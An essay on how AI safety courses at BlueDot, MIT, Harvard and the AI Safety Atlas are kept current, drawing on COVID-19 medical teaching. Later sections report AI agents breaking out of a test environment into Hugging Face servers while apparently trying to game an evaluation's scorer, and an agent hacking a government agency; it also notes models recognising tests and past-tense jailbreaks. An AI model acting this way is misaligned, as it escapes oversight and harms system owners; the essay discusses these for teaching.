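Some trainees' appraisals reached readers outside the classroom. At Johns Hopkins, more than 50 faculty, students and scientists ran the Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium, which reviewed new papers and preprints and picked out those that could improve the pandemic response. It was still running a year into the pandemic. Emily Gurley, one of its leaders, told The Johns Hopkins News-Letter that poor communication of evidence to the public had been a serious weakness of the response (*The Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium continues to review COVID-19 studies*, 2021).

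Work like this met a need for independent opinions on preprints, which open comments on preprint servers usually did not provide. Brierley and colleagues found that only 28 of the 184 preprints in their sample had received any comments on the server, and they cite research that found few such comments amount to a full review.

Trainees probably take more care over a review that others will use. Boodman and colleagues report that the Manitoba students became more engaged when they saw their answers influence policy, and came to understand confounding, blinding and randomisation better. The organisers also report that medical leaders called the newsletter their most reliable weekly source on COVID-19. These are the organisers' own impressions, without a test or comparison group. The design is still promising because the reader's question limits the search and someone senior reads each answer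 before anyone relies on it.

Students who publish reviews under a university's name may dismiss a good paper or endorse a bad one. Manitoba reduced this risk with two rounds of editing by more senior staff. A programme without such supervision would do better to keep its reviews within the class.

### What the courses gained and risked

For many students the alternative was no course at all. At Michigan the student-written course was the only formal teaching for clinical students at that point in the pandemic, and they had been teaching themselves from the news, social media and one another. Material that specialists had read was almost certainly better than that. Requiring peer-reviewed evidence would also have delayed some of the best material, because results from RECOVERY, the largest trial of its kind on COVID-19 treatments, first appeared in preprints.

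Mistakes in the material were riskier the sooner readers would treat patients. Most American students were at home, so teachers could correct an April mistake about a drug before those students treated anyone, though final-year students had less time. Harvard's modules also reached people who expected to use them almost immediately, including a student in the Philippines who thought the government would soon send graduating students to hospitals, and a doctor in Angola, which then had four known cases. Online material for readers like these needs more frequent checking than a course for students who are months away from treating patients.

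Unreviewed claims could also do harm outside the classroom. Davidson and colleagues cite two small, biased preprints that wrongly claimed smoking protected against COVID-19. Heavy media coverage followed, and in some countries people bought more nicotine products and took up smoking. Doctors meet patients who have read such stories, which is a good reason to have students explain to a patient what is wrong with a weak preprint.

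### After the emergency

The conditions that produced the courses ended when clinical rotations resumed and lecturers returned to their usual teaching. Indiana's organisers named high turnover as a general weakness of student-led courses, because the students who write them graduate and others have to take over.

The Arkansas team adapted its course for junior doctors, graduate students and the public, and was still updating it in September 2020. Michigan's organisers planned an open version, but copyright law let them share articles only with their own students. A school that hopes to share a course should link to its readings from the start instead of copying them.

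Harvard's modules spread furthest. *Learning During and From a Crisis* (2021) reports nearly 80,000 users in 132 countries, translations into 28 languages, and use at more than 30 other American medical schools. At that point the authors' immediate aim was to keep the curriculum current for the coming months. Wide use made this harder, since a correction to the English text would also have had to reach the translations and any courses that had borrowed from it.

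Harvard Medical School students eventually stopped regularly updating their *Medical Student COVID-19 Curriculum*, explaining that good resources for medical students had become widely available. This was a sound reason, and they announced the decision at the top of the front page, which many living reviews don't do when their authors move on. But the copy of that page in the online library MEDBOX still includes, a few paragraphs further down, a promise to update the content every weekend.

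## How AI safety courses are revised now

Harvard's medical students could stop updating their COVID-19 modules because other people had written good ones. Teachers of AI safety can't expect to stop updating their courses while companies keep releasing new models. No outside body tells them what to cover or when to revise it, so they decide for themselves.

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit based in London, teaches free online courses in small groups. MIT AI Alignment, a student group, runs an eight-week reading group called AI Safety Fundamentals. The computer scientist Boaz Barak teaches CS 2881, a graduate course at Harvard. The AI Safety Atlas is an online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA).

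| Course | Who decides | How often it changes | Known triggers | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | Staff, after consulting experts | Between rounds and during them; redesigned in 2025 | Feedback, new research, OpenAI's o3 model | Public posts in 2024 and 2025 |
| MIT | Student organisers | Between spring and summer 2026 | Not stated | Old outline kept online, without reasons |
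| Harvard | Barak and his teaching staff | Every year and during term | New papers | Schedules, videos and students' notes |
| Atlas | Its authors | No published timetable | Not stated | No version number in its suggested citation |

### BlueDot's course from 2022 to 2026

BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* dates the organisation to August 2022, but its founders had already run an AI safety course before then. They started the course because newcomers to a Cambridge reading group couldn't follow the papers, and experienced members kept explaining the same ideas. Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, worked on the first curriculum with one of the founders. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* credits him with designing the content for a later round, by which time he had moved to OpenAI. The course therefore began largely as one specialist's view of what beginners should read.

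BlueDot ran versions of the alignment course in March 2023, March 2024 and June 2024. BlueDot Impact (2024) explained the June changes in a public post. The staff dropped a preliminary week on machine learning, which had readings but no discussion, because participants confused it with their introductory meeting. They moved its most important content into the first week.

They also added a session on adversarial robustness (making a model withstand people who try to trick it), machine unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) and AI control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it worked against its developers). The course had left out robustness and unlearning, although researchers were working on both and participants had asked about them. Control had fit awkwardly into the week on technical governance. The extra session also brought the course to eight sessions, the usual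 length of BlueDot's courses.

Much of this revision addressed confusion and scheduling problems, so only part of it reflects changes in the field. The staff made smaller updates more quickly, and planned to keep adjusting the course each week using feedback from participants and discussion facilitators.

BlueDot otherwise left the course mostly unchanged, citing excellent feedback and its small staff. Participants' satisfaction is a weak guide to whether a course is current, because beginners rarely know what a teacher has left out. Some participants noticed the missing topics in 2024, but within about a year the staff found larger gaps.

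BlueDot also removed agent foundations, the theoretical study of rational agents, from its course. The June 2024 post does not mention this, so the staff probably made the change in another round of revisions. There are reasonable grounds for the removal, since theoretical work may take too long to produce useful results if powerful AI arrives soon, and beginners get little from a week whose purpose they can't see. But newcomers who take only the current course may never hear of the subject, and they couldn't learn from the course page that BlueDot once taught it.

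The 2025 redesign followed OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024. BlueDot Impact (2025) concluded from the model's test results that the pace of AI progress had shifted. Its staff interviewed more than 50 experts about how soon AI could pose major risks, how costly AI would be to control, and how much evidence governments would need before acting.

The experts disagreed about strategy. Those most worried about malicious users tended to favour central government control over training and deploying AI, while those most worried about concentrated power preferred decentralised training and a more resilient society. BlueDot settled on defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection so that one failure doesn't cause a disaster. Its five layers are preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous abilities, constraining what models can do, withstanding attacks,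 and adapting society to advanced AI.

This framework can accommodate both views, and it made the curriculum much broader. BlueDot planned separate tracks on strategy, governance, defensive engineering and technical safety, and planned to start launching them in late 2025. It advertised for specialists to run each track and design its courses with leading experts.

The technical track became shorter. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, as still advertised in May 2025, had eight weeks of classes at four to five hours a week, or 32 to 40 hours in total. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* now takes 30 hours, over either six days or six weeks, and a 30-hour project is a separate course.

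The units in BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI* cover training safer models, detecting danger, understanding how models work inside and minimising harm. In the last unit, participants choose what to work on next. For the hour on how companies test their models, they choose one company to study from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so BlueDot can update one company's material without changing the others'.

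Some content survived the redesign, such as constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles. A graduate of the March 2024 course mentioned learning about it, and a participant's summary of the redesigned course, *Technical AI Safety* (2025), includes it. BlueDot dropped the machine learning week in 2024, but it now directs people without that background to a separate two-hour introductory course called AI Foundations.

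BlueDot doesn't seem to have published a similar account of changes since 2025. No title in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026), or on the blog's list of posts up to November, announces a revised curriculum. The course page has no version date or list of changes. The staff may well have replaced readings in 2026, but an outsider can't tell which ones.

BlueDot Impact is still trying out new formats. For four days from 31 August 2026, 24 people in Berkeley read primary sources on AI capabilities and risks, discussed them and argued assigned positions in debates (BlueDot Impact, *Context Week*, 2026). BlueDot has called this an experiment and has not said whether its regular courses will change as a result.

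BlueDot also lets other groups copy and adapt its materials, which makes old versions harder to correct. Under BlueDot Impact's *Running Versions of Our Courses (2026)*, organisers must use a different name, credit BlueDot and accept the materials "as is". BlueDot asks them to report how many people finished and what went wrong, but it doesn't promise to tell them when it replaces a reading. Groups that send students to BlueDot's website will get the current version, but those that saved the documents may still be using an old one.

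### Spring and summer at MIT

The two outlines of MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) allow a direct comparison between terms.

| Week | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-paced | Introduction to machine learning | Same |
| 1 | Transformative AI and current trajectory | Renamed "Trends & Timelines", with the same description |
| 2 | Outer alignment: whether the goals developers set match what they intend | Same |
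| 3 | Inner alignment: deception and goals that generalise badly | Same |
| 4 | Threat models, from bioterrorism to people gradually losing influence | Same |
| 5 | Control and scalable oversight (supervising AI that may outperform its supervisors) | Same |
| 6 | Interpretability and evaluations | Partly replaced |
| 7 | Governance and liability | Same |
| 8 | Research and careers | Same |

For week 6, the organisers kept two ways of studying a model's internal workings. They replaced alignment auditing and tests of what a model can do and tends to do with natural language autoencoders (which turn a model's internal activity into text), evaluation awareness (a model recognising that someone is testing it) and detecting deceptive AI.

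The spring outline has about 35 topics, so the organisers dropped roughly 6% of them in a few months. The outlines don't list readings, which means the real change could be larger or smaller. It would be larger if the organisers assigned new papers in a week whose description stayed the same, and smaller if they moved the material on testing to another week.

As of September 2026, MIT AI Alignment's current page is the summer one. It links to the spring outline, so students can see what changed between terms, which they can't do on BlueDot's course page. The MIT organisers give no reasons for the changes, so a teacher elsewhere can't tell whether they dropped alignment auditing because it mattered less or because they ran out of time.

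### Harvard's changing syllabus

Barak announced CS 2881 in 2025 with a list of 19 questions the course might consider. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, he warned that the class would probably not get to many of them and would work out what to cover as it went along. He had also publicly asked for ideas, and replies to *Call for suggestions* proposed recent papers, such as a study measuring the length of tasks AI can complete.

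Barak (2025) left parts of the *CS 2881R* schedule open. The student experiments for five of the 13 lectures were still "to be determined", as were the readings for two. One lecture was titled "Emotional Reliance and Persuasion", but its listed topics were regulation, standards and audits, apparently left over from an earlier plan.

Students disagreed about this approach in their official evaluations (Harvard, 2025). One praised Barak for choosing very recent papers, including some published that same week, and another liked the constantly updated syllabus. One student complained that he changed topics and readings less than a week before class. Others wanted earlier notice of the projects, which had not been on the syllabus at the start of term.

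A teacher can set a deadline for changing the readings. At Stanford, Persily, Reich and colleagues tell students on their AI governance course that readings may change until two weeks before a lecture. That is probably late enough for most purposes, since few papers become essential within two weeks, and a lecturer can still mention a new result in class.

Moving quickly also made the course depend on people who do the research. Of the ten guest speakers named on the 2025 schedule, eight worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One student wrote that the course took "current industry work on AI safety as gospel" and wanted more open debate with the speakers. The head teaching assistant reported in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that students in general wanted time to question guests, though feedback was mostly positive. In *Learnings from AI safety course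 so far*, Barak, who also works part-time at OpenAI, acknowledged the potential conflict of interest and said he was trying to invite a range of speakers.

The assignments were easier to keep current. Applicants had to reproduce a version of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves badly more widely. For the midterm, students had to recreate a result from one of five papers and add something of their own, such as a test on another model. Staff can replace the papers each year and keep the rest of the assignment, much as a security teacher can use a newer breach to teach the same principle.

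Students who recreate a paper's results also check them. The head teaching assistant thought universities could usefully investigate how well AI safety findings hold up, since many papers report only that someone tried a method and it worked. He found that reproducing a paper's main figure was hard for students but easy to mark, though he warned that AI tools might eventually make the task too easy.

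All this took a lot of staff time, which he expected to fall once the course had a settled structure. He recommended keeping most of the format but starting the final projects earlier and sharing the marking criteria in advance.

By 8 October 2026, the course had reached its sixth lecture of the new year, according to Barak's blog. All six resemble lectures from 2025.

| 2026 lecture | Closest lecture in 2025 |
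|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 1. Introduction |
| 2. Cyber capabilities | 3. Adversarial robustness, jailbreaks, prompt injection and security |
| 3. Modern language model training and inference | 2. Modern language model training |
| 4. Recursive self-improvement and AI trajectories | 6. Recursive self-improvement |
| 5. Economics of AI | 9. Economic impacts |
| 6. Grading, reward hacking and alignment | 8. Scheming, reward hacking and deception |

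Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, moved two weeks earlier in the course, and economics moved four weeks earlier. Nicholas Carlini spoke on security in both years, but his subject changed from attacks on AI models to what AI can do in cybersecurity. Two academic economists replaced OpenAI's chief economist in the economics lecture. Two 2025 lectures, on the written specifications for how models should behave and on companies' content policies, have not reappeared so far, though Barak may have scheduled them for later in the term.

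So the subjects lasted much better than one would expect from the weekly readings. Barak keeps student notes for each lecture online, often with a video, which gives later teachers a fuller record than a syllabus could. They can see what he taught each year but have to guess why he changed it.

### A textbook that can change

Courses like these assign papers and blog posts written for many different audiences. A proposal on the funding platform Manifund describes existing AI safety courses as "a patchwork of many external links" and argues that varying style and difficulty make them hard to follow. Its authors are writing the Atlas to replace that patchwork with one continuous text.

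*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) lists four authors, two advisers and funding from Open Philanthropy. Markov Grey is the main author, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA, coordinates the project. According to the proposal, some courses and universities had already used an early version.

An online textbook suits a fast-moving field because its authors can correct one chapter without waiting for a new edition. But a teacher also needs to know which version students have read. The suggested citation for the Atlas gives the year 2024 but no version number, so two students who cite it a year apart could be referring to different text. CyBOK, the cybersecurity reference work, numbers its versions to avoid this problem.

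The Atlas also depends on a few people having time to maintain it. The proposal requests funding for the team to work on it full time, and argues that each hour of their work saves readers hundreds of hours. That may be true of the first version, but funders often find it easier to pay for a new book than for years of small corrections.

### The International AI Safety Report

The field's closest equivalent to a shared living summary is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments asked for at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the independent experts who write it, and a panel nominated by about 30 countries and several international organisations advises them.

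The International AI Safety Report came out in an interim version in May 2024 and in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Its team also released two shorter updates between the full editions because it thought the field was moving too fast for a single annual publication. The October 2025 update covered what AI systems could do and the risks that followed, and the November update covered safeguards and risk management.

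The International AI Safety Report is updated more often than most textbooks, but it is not a living guideline. NICE searched for new COVID-19 studies every week and could revise a single recommendation. The report is revised through new editions or separate updates, so a teacher who wants to know whether one claim still holds has to compare the documents. It also summarises evidence without recommending policies, so it gives teachers no guidance on what students should conclude.

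It is hard to tell how much courses use the report. Barak's 2025 reading lists on model training, recursive self-improvement and scheming do not include it. BlueDot and MIT publish outlines that mostly name topics, so their participants may read it even if the outlines don't mention it. BlueDot consulted published work on AI safety strategy for its redesign but doesn't say whether that included the report.

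### What organisers know about results

BlueDot Impact publishes the most figures on outcomes, all of which it compiled itself. According to the title of a 2024 post listed on its blog, the share of its 2022 alignment participants working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%. This suggests that many people entered the field after the course, but it doesn't show how many did so because of it. Most people apply to a course like this because they are already thinking of changing jobs, and some would have done so without it.

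BlueDot's later figures are hard to compare. In 2025 it said around 1,000 of its roughly 5,000 trainees worked in "high-impact jobs". By late November 2026 it had trained more than 10,000 people, but said only that "100s" were working on making AI go well. BlueDot probably changed what it counts, since the number of trainees doing this kind of work is unlikely to have fallen while the total doubled.

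BlueDot Impact's alumni totals were also inconsistent. Its home page listed more than 6,000 alumni in March 2026, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, but a description it still published in July gave the number trained as over 5,000.

Harvard collected its evaluation independently of the teaching staff. Students gave CS 2881 an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department, though only 35 of the 65 enrolled students answered that question. Of the 32 who said how much the course had affected their plans for study or work, 18 (56%) answered "quite a bit" or "very much so".

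These students were unusually keen. The course received 274 expressions of interest, and staff chose among applicants partly by their scores on the first homework. The students' answers also measure satisfaction and intentions, as do most evaluations of the COVID-19 courses, which is a weakness. The reproduced results and project papers, many of which Harvard put online, are better evidence of skill because outsiders can check them, but they don't show how much students could already do before the course.

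None of these organisers has published a test of what participants know before and after a course, or a comparison with people who studied the same readings alone. MIT's programme page gives no results. Without such evidence, organisers can't tell whether replacing a topic or reading improved their course.

### Borrowing from other fields

AI safety courses often borrow content from older fields. Barak's questions for 2025 included what AI safety could learn from aviation, transport safety and computer security. The lecture on adversarial robustness covered buffer overflows and SQL injection, two long-standing ways of attacking software. BlueDot explains defence in depth with examples from nuclear reactors and aircraft. One part of its technical course is called "Break the kill chain", after a military term that cybersecurity also uses for the stages of an attack.

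There is much less sign of borrowing in how organisers teach or revise the courses. In their published materials, BlueDot, MIT and Harvard do not credit evidence-based medicine, living guidelines or cybersecurity curriculum standards for any of their practices. Some practices are still similar. Harvard's students check published results and write notes for public readers, much as Manitoba's medical students reviewed COVID-19 papers for doctors. Teachers could easily have come up with these ideas independently, since reproducing papers is an ordinary part of research training.

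Organisers may bring habits from earlier jobs. Grey, the Atlas's main author, used to work in software development and cybersecurity, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*. Software developers routinely number their releases and list what changed in each, so he would know the practice well.

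## Which practices carry over to AI safety, and where they do not

Living guidelines stayed current as long as an organisation paid people to search for new evidence every week, and medical students could write COVID-19 modules because specialists checked their drafts. Other practices depended on similar conditions, so before borrowing one, AI safety teachers should ask whether their field can meet the same conditions.

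### Measuring how long findings last

The French liver specialists could estimate a half-life because they had 474 conclusions dating back to 1945, and other researchers had spent decades testing many of them. AI safety has few old findings about language models and few attempts to repeat them. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for independent tests of their central claim. None cited a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study, in which outsiders try to make a system misbehave. Navaie classified the papers alone, and with only ten papers, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a test could be as high as 28%. A paper also can't cite a later replication, so other researchers may have tested some of these claims since.

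Nobody seems to have published a half-life for AI safety findings, whether based on citation ages, expert judgments or repeated experiments. The nearest measurements concern the age of the models that researchers test. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) audited 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was typically 281 days old when the study came out. Thirty-five studies included a model family that already had a public successor, and only three clearly reran some of their tests on a newer model. Iacono chose the studies for variety and without a second screener, so they may not be typical. Despite its title, the audit does not estimate a rate of decay.

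*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 18,574 papers on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It scores the models tested in those papers on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI and compares them with the best model available at the time. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about four points a year. Most papers don't state when the tests took place, so many of the dates are estimates. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may simply be more careful, but the larger figure still needs some caution.

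Neither study is specifically about AI safety, and neither measures how many conclusions would change on a newer model. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that distance from the frontier "is not distance from truth". To find out how many conclusions still hold, someone would have to rerun old experiments on new models, which is difficult. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) notes that alignment benchmarks need fresh curation for each model, because the tasks become easier as models improve. When a new model passes an old test, the original problem may have gone away, or the test may have become too easy to detect it.

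Teachers of AI safety can't yet get numbers from this practice, but they can start collecting the data. If organisers recorded when they added and dropped each reading, and why they dropped it, they would have material for a survival analysis within a few years, as long as they also counted the readings still in use. The reasons matter because organisers may drop a reading either because its findings were refuted or because the timetable was crowded.

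### How many readings go stale in six months

Until someone measures the real rate, a teacher can at least compare assumptions. Suppose a course has 40 readings and they go stale at a constant rate, with half of them stale after h years. The expected number of stale readings after t years is then

40 × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

Shojania and colleagues found that systematic reviews take a median of 5.5 years to go stale. At that rate, about 6% of the readings, or 2.4, go stale in six months. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites a shorter median of just under three years for reviews in fields that publish very quickly. The table's one-year median for AI safety is an assumption, chosen to show what a much faster field would require.

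| Assumed median life | Stale after six months | Stale after a year | Time until four readings are stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years | 2.4 | 4.7 | 10 months |
| 3 years | 4.4 | 8.3 | 5.5 months |
| 1 year | 11.7 | 20 | 8 weeks |

To keep no more than a tenth of the list stale, a teacher would have to revise it every ten months on the first assumption and every eight weeks on the last, which would mean revising it in the middle of term. "Stale" here means that a careful author would want to change something, as it did for the systematic reviews. Many stale readings would still be mostly right.

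Every course mixes different kinds of reading, though. Iacono suggests that claims about what current systems can do, and how they rank, are the most sensitive to a new release, while findings about people and institutions often last longer. Nobody has tested this proposal, but it helps with planning. If 15 of the 40 readings report results on particular models and go stale after a median of one year, and the other 25 have a median of 5.5 years, about six will be stale after six months, and four or five of those will be among the 15. The teacher could find roughly three-quarters of the stale readings by checking only those 15.

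The formula assumes that each reading goes out of date separately, but one event can make several outdated on the same day.

### One rewrite and the readings it overtook

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how the first version worked. Anthropic defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. If it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause.

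On 24 February 2026 the company released version 3.0 without that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A course that taught the pledge as current in January was out of date by March. In the same week, a teacher might have had to replace or annotate the policy itself, any explainer that summarised it and any comparison of companies' frameworks that relied on it.

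Students who had read only summaries could also have misunderstood the old pledge. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which says that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fall behind. This is a little softer than the "binary trigger" Semafor describes, which is a good reason to assign the document as well as the news story.

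The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to 8 July 2026. The first lasted about 13 months, while the four updates after version 3.0 came 27 to 43 days apart. Some of these updates may be small corrections, but a syllabus that links to "the current policy" could send students to a different text from one month to the next. Teachers should give the version number and check it before each term. The abandoned pledge is still worth an hour of class time, because students can ask why a company made a promise, why it withdrew it and whether anyone could have made the company keep it.

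### Teaching students to appraise evidence

Evidence-based medicine (EBM) gives students an agreed ranking of evidence about treatments, with good randomised trials above studies of patients' records. AI safety has no such ranking. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey about AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, sorts its evidence into four classes by how directly it bears on those systems, but says the classes are "not a quality ranking". Navaie has proposed eight principles and a scoring rubric for alignment research, but has tried the rubric on only eight papers.

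Appraisal carries over anyway, because its most useful questions do not depend on a ranking. A medical student asks which patients were in the trial, what the researchers compared, which outcome they measured and how large the difference was. An AI safety student can ask which model the researchers tested and with what settings, and then ask the same remaining questions. Asking which model was tested is especially useful because Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited draw conclusions about "AI" in general, although the researchers had tested particular models. A student should be as cautious about applying such a conclusion to other models as a doctor would be about applying the results of a drug trial in young men to an elderly woman.

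Students also need a skill that EBM courses emphasise less. A trial usually looks for a benefit, whereas a safety test often has to support the claim that something will not happen. Suppose a company reports that its new model refused all 1,000 harmful requests in a test. If the model's true failure rate were 0.3%, it would still get through 1,000 requests without a failure about 5% of the time:

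0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05

Passing all 1,000 tests does not confidently rule out three failures in every thousand requests. As a rough rule, the highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect score is 3 divided by the number of tests. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. Even then, a service that handled a million harmful requests could let through up to 1,000.

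Even this limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Bengio and colleagues report that people can get past some safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A drug doesn't behave differently because it is in a trial, so a student trained only on medical examples would probably not think to ask whether a model had recognised the test.

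### A shared living summary

NICE could keep its COVID-19 advice current because it had staff to watch the evidence and could revise each recommendation separately. AI safety partly meets these conditions. The *International AI Safety Report* has a large group of writers and a secretariat at the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. The team can publish twice within six weeks, as it did with its two updates between editions, released on 15 October and 25 November 2025 (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

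A conventional review would be too slow for some topics in AI safety. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* found a median of eight months between the last search and publication across 300 medical reviews. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that from January to August 2025, a similar period, the length of software tasks that the best AI systems could complete half the time rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours. A review with a typical medical delay would have understated this ability by a factor of three when it came out.

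Safety claims can need changing almost as quickly. The February 2026 edition concluded that models in laboratory settings showed rudimentary forms of abilities relevant to escaping human control, but typically failed in basic ways or got caught. In July, five months after that edition was published, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for publishing AI models, as Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) recounts. The February edition defines loss of control as a situation where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so this incident does not qualify. But a careful author would now want to add the case, and Shojania and colleagues would have counted that as a signal for an update.

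A living summary is therefore worth having for a few narrow questions, such as how often models recognise tests or which safeguards outsiders have broken. Covering the whole field would probably exhaust the people doing it. One team that updated a review of animal studies of nerve pain after three years had 11,000 new publications to screen, and Cochrane's living reviews faltered when authors returned to their normal jobs. The summary should also leave out recommendations, even though they make NICE's guidelines convenient. The *International AI Safety Report* makes none, and its experts disagree too much about the largest risks for a single list of advice to represent their views.

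### An outside standard with a review date

American colleges keep their cybersecurity degrees in line with the NSA's knowledge units because they want its Center of Academic Excellence title, which the NSA can take away. No organisation has similar power over AI safety courses. The courses at BlueDot, MIT and Harvard do not need an accreditor to approve their AI safety content, and people do not need a licence to work in the field. The closest equivalent is the NSA's new SecureAI programme, which leaves out most of alignment.

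A standard could spread if an official body wanted one. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) lists 73 majors, 89 minors and 118 concentrations in AI at American colleges, any of which could include a required unit on safety. But it also discusses an argument by Holland-Minkley and colleagues that no model curriculum can capture the diversity of computer science programmes. They propose a process for each college to apply guidelines to its own circumstances.

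An outside standard for content does not carry over at present, since nobody can enforce it and there is too little agreement about what belongs in it. The review date does carry over, because any organiser can print the dates of the last and next revisions on the course page. This is weaker than the NSA's arrangement, since an organiser can miss the date without penalty, but readers could at least see that it had passed. Two courses could also agree to check each other's reading lists once a year, which would give each an outside reviewer without an accreditor.

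### Lessons built on recent incidents

A security breach makes a good lesson when someone outside the company has investigated it and it illustrates a principle that will outlast the case. AI safety now has a few such incidents, and the Hugging Face break-in is probably the best. Infobae reports that nobody had ordered the models to break in and that they were trying to cheat on an evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August 2026 and judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

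A class could open with this difference, just as a class on the stolen signing key could open with Microsoft's corrected explanation. Students could mark which statements came from OpenAI, from journalists and from METR, and ask what evidence would distinguish cheating from curiosity about the scorer. As in the email case, they could then list everything the agents could reach and, separately, everything the evaluation needed them to reach, which again applies the principle of least privilege. The next year, the teacher can use a newer incident and have students make the same two lists.

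Some incidents are not yet documented well enough to teach in depth. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked into one of the country's government agencies that June. The Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* calls it the first known case of a rogue AI attacking a government agency. The public learned about it three months late, from a politician's announcement rather than an investigation. A teacher could mention it in a lecture but wait for a technical account before building an exercise on it.

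Students can help find cases. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, and *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023) describes a class that used it. Teams of five spent up to 15 minutes looking for a recent incident missing from the database, then submitted a report on it. Teams that found nothing described how they had searched. Students can look for new incidents every term, so the exercise stays current with almost no work from the teacher. However, the paper's questionnaire asked students for feedback on the tool, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether they could analyse a new incident.

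Teaching from incident reports carries over well to AI safety, as long as the syllabus is not based on them alone. People can report only the failures they notice, and some of the most serious risks have not produced any incidents.

### Student-written modules

In 2020, medical students had an empty timetable, one urgent subject and specialists who agreed to check what they wrote. Teachers of AI safety rarely have any of these, because students take the courses alongside other work, the subject is broad, and the specialists are busy. Most of Harvard's guest speakers in 2025 worked at AI companies, so the most obvious reviewers would often be checking material about their own employers.

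Asking students to write a whole course would therefore be a mistake in most places, and would leave the next group with text to maintain. Smaller assignments are better, like the single questions that Manitoba's students answered for doctors. An AI safety student could rerun one published result on a newer model and write two pages on what changed. Iacono's audit suggests that few published studies do this, so even a modest note could add new information.

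A teacher who assigns papers to reproduce would have to require a good deal of explanation as well as the result, because a student who can explain why a result did or did not reappear has learned more than one who only hands in a working script. Harvard's head teaching assistant expected AI tools to make reproducing papers easier, and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes AI systems that improved models on ten known alignment failures.

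### Labelled preprints

Medical teachers in 2020 could assign preprints responsibly if students knew what they were reading and someone discussed the papers with them. AI safety teachers can meet both conditions. They also have a stronger reason to use preprints than medical schools had, because waiting for better evidence means studying older systems.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the age of the models tested in 5,775 medical studies. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint. Researchers move on to newer models, but this offsets only 56% of the lag that would otherwise build up. The typical model in the census of retirements was retired within 17 months, so a student who read only randomised trials would often be reading about a model that nobody could use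 any more.

Iacono found a similar gap, with a median model age of 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints. If findings about models had a median life of one year from the model's release, about half of the results in those journal articles would be out of date by publication. But recent preprints don't always contain recent evidence. Three preprints in the audit went online on 15 July 2026, and the newest model each one tested was between 455 and 722 days old.

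Besides "not peer-reviewed", the label should give the version of the paper, the exact model, the date of the tests and whether anyone has repeated them on a later model. Teachers often won't be able to find all of these details. Only seven of Iacono's 40 studies identified the model precisely, and Gringras and Salahshoor found that 18.4% of full-text papers gave the date of the evaluation. Writing "date not given" on the reading list still helps students judge how widely the result applies.

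### Where AI safety differs from both fields

AI researchers, unlike doctors, have their subject of study replaced every year or two. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) followed 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them and counted how many papers used each model as a research tool. Models released in 2019 reached peak use after about four years, and those released in 2023 after about a year and a half. Each later release year was associated with a 23% shorter lifespan, defined as the time that use stayed above half its peak.

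The trend is probably real but may be exaggerated. Trišović excluded models whose use was still rising, which removes the longest-lived ones. This affects recent years most because recent models have had the least time to peak. Survival analysis is designed to avoid this problem. Trišović reports that the result held when she changed the minimum age for including a model.

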